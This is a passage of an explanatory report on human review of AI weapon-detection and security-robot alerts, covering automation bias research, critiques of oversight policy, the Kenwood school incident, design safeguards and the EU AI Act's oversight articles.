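Automated suggestions can mislead experts too. For *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did much better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from about 82% to about 45%.

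Face matching is closer to the work of a robot's reviewer. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave people a photograph and a short list of possible matches picked by an algorithm. With adult faces, students made mistakes more than half the time. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than the students, while specially trained examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate. Daily practice may therefore be a poor substitute for training, possibly because passport officers seldom learn which of their decisions were wrong. A reviewer of robot alerts could easily have the same problem.

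In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) studied about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory system as from a fair one. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and warn that explanations from an AI system can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people. A note beside the picture explaining why the software detected a knife might therefore make review worse.

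#### The opposite mistake

Reviewers can also become too ready to dismiss alerts. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in pictures that resembled luggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

In the example with 50 robots, about one alert in 54 involves a real weapon, so the assumed 90% pass rate for real weapons may be too high. A reviewer who missed 30% of them would dismiss nearly three of the 9.5 genuine alerts each night.

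Automation bias and repeated false alarms seem to influence reviewers in opposite ways, and which has the stronger effect probably depends on how often the alerts are correct. A reviewer whose system is nearly always right learns to agree with it, while one who has dismissed 50 false alerts about umbrellas since midnight learns to dismiss the next one. Both reviewers are judging by what usually happens instead of by the image in front of them.

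### Do oversight rules do more harm than good?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies themselves do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty or controversial system without fixing it. For example, a school board that would never buy software whose alerts were wrong 98% of the time might buy it if the vendor promised that a human would verify every alert.

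Green wants agencies to show, before they use a system, that it suits the task and that evidence supports the kind of human oversight they plan. The public or its representatives could then review that case and reject it. He doesn't propose removing human reviewers, which could make things worse. At Kenwood, district staff recognised the mistake within two minutes, and Omnilert's staff keep 96% of the software's flags from reaching a school.

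A harder objection is that this approval could become a formality too. A committee may check a vendor's long report no more carefully than a tired reviewer checks a picture. Green's approach still has an advantage, because a committee can take weeks and ask for test results, while the reviewer has about a minute. His demand for evidence also seems reasonable for robots, since a buyer could plant false alerts and measure how many the reviewers pass before any alerts go to the police.

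In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame when a complex system fails, which protects the system's reputation. She compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control-room light led operators to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. The operators took much of the blame, although the control room's design had contributed to the failure.

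Kenwood fits this pattern fairly well. Omnilert said the system had "operated as designed", and the superintendent said the program "did what it was supposed to do", which left the principal as the one who had made the mistake. The lawsuit also names the safety director who helped cancel the alert. Yet the inspector general found that the layout of the messages, which other people had chosen, made the principal's mistake more likely.

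One reply to Elish is that the nearest person is sometimes really at fault. A reviewer who passed every alert without opening it would deserve some blame, and people may check more carefully if they expect to answer for their decisions. Skitka and her colleagues found some support for this in later experiments, where people held accountable for their accuracy made fewer automation errors. Another reply is that courts can spread the blame more widely than Elish fears. The Kenwood suit names the vendor, the county and the school board, though how much of the blame they bear will depend on the court.

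Neither reply justifies holding a reviewer responsible for failing to do something they couldn't have done. If the night's 510 alerts leave 70 seconds for each, it is unfair to blame the reviewer for missing a detail that took three minutes to find. The person who decided that one reviewer was enough would be more to blame.

### Designs that help

#### Footage before the label

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some pairs came with a label giving an earlier decision that the faces were the same person or different people. The labels shifted the threshold at which people called two faces a match by a full step on the rating scale, but didn't make people any worse at telling faces apart. The effect was the same whether the earlier decision supposedly came from a computer or a person.

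The system could show the reviewer the clip first and record their answer to a neutral question, such as "What is he holding?", before revealing the label and score. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested a similar idea in *To Trust or to Think*, using a task about healthier meals. People relied less on wrong AI advice when the program forced them to think first, for example by making them decide before they saw the advice. They also liked these versions least, so a firm might be tempted to switch them off. A reviewer who opens a clip from a weapon detector can also guess the label, unless the system mixes ordinary clips in with the alerts.

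#### Limits on workload

*Performance consequences of automation-induced complacency* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) found that people often missed an automated system's failures while also doing other tasks, but were good at noticing them when watching the system was their only job. A guard who reviews alerts while answering the phone and opening gates is also doing several tasks at once.

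Adding a second reviewer would cut the wait by much more than half. With one reviewer taking a minute over each of the 510 alerts, the average wait was nearly three minutes. With two reviewers sharing the same queue, it would be about seven seconds. A firm could instead cap the number of alerts per hour by raising the detector's threshold when there are too many, but it would then miss weapons to save on wages, and it should tell its customers about that trade-off.

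#### Planted test alerts

Airports already insert false images of weapons into luggage scans to keep screeners alert. *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) provides the best experimental support for this practice. Several attempts to stop people missing rare targets failed, but a short burst of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback worked. The improvement lasted for a while after targets became rare again.

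Planted alerts should include harmless objects as well as weapons, or reviewers will learn that the safe answer is always to pass an alert on. Because the company knows the correct answer to each planted alert, it can also measure reviewers' errors in a way that real alerts don't allow. If reviewers passed on 40 of 100 planted umbrellas and phones, the company would know its review was close to the bottom row of the table. The software must stop every test alert before it reaches a guard or the police.

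#### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each passed 90% of true alerts and 5% of false ones, and both had to agree, the 50 robots would produce about 7.7 correct alerts and 1.3 false ones a night. Precision would rise from 25% with one reviewer to 86%, but about one more weapon would be missed each night. These figures assume that the reviewers make independent mistakes, which they probably won't, because an image that misleads one person is likely to mislead another.

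In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the computer had not flagged and to follow its wrong advice. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss unflagged events.

At Kenwood, however, the second group of reviewers caught what the first had missed, though one case can't show how often that happens. The difference may be that the district's staff reviewed the image as a separate step, while crew members sat side by side and could leave the checking to each other. A second reviewer should therefore see the clip without knowing what the first one decided, and preferably with something new to look at, such as another camera's view.

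#### A cancellation that reaches the officers

Cancelling an alert should change the alert itself, so that anyone who opens the old link sees "cancelled" across the picture, including when they enlarge it or take a screenshot. The evidence for this is the Kenwood case, in which one person missed a text message that mattered more than every other safeguard.

Dispatchers also need to know when an alert has been cancelled. If the alert and the police dispatch record had shared an incident number, the 7:17 p.m. call about Kenwood would have brought up the 7:06 cancellation. The dispatcher could still have sent officers, since the principal might have seen something new, but the officers would have known that three people had looked at the picture and found no gun. Officers already on the way should have to acknowledge a cancellation by radio, because they may not have read the message.

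### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties. It covers systems that the act classes as high-risk. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot when it is behaving abnormally;
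- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 separately requires organisations that use such a system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters most in Kenwood, where reviewers had the power to cancel an alert but not to prevent its reinstatement.

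For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate, so it may not apply to some of the users whose mistakes would matter most.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a law that took effect on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the act lists as high-risk, including remote biometric identification and some police uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

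Green's criticism also applies to Article 14. The article requires designers to help the overseer stay aware of automation bias, but in the experiment with two-person crews, training about that bias didn't make people better at noticing events the computer had missed. The article sets no limit on alerts per hour and no minimum share of false alerts that reviewers must catch. It also may not cover every guard robot. A robot that matches faces to a list is fairly clearly in the high-risk category, but one that only looks for people or guns fits the listed uses less clearly. Software that mistook a bag of crisps for a gun in a European school might therefore not be covered.
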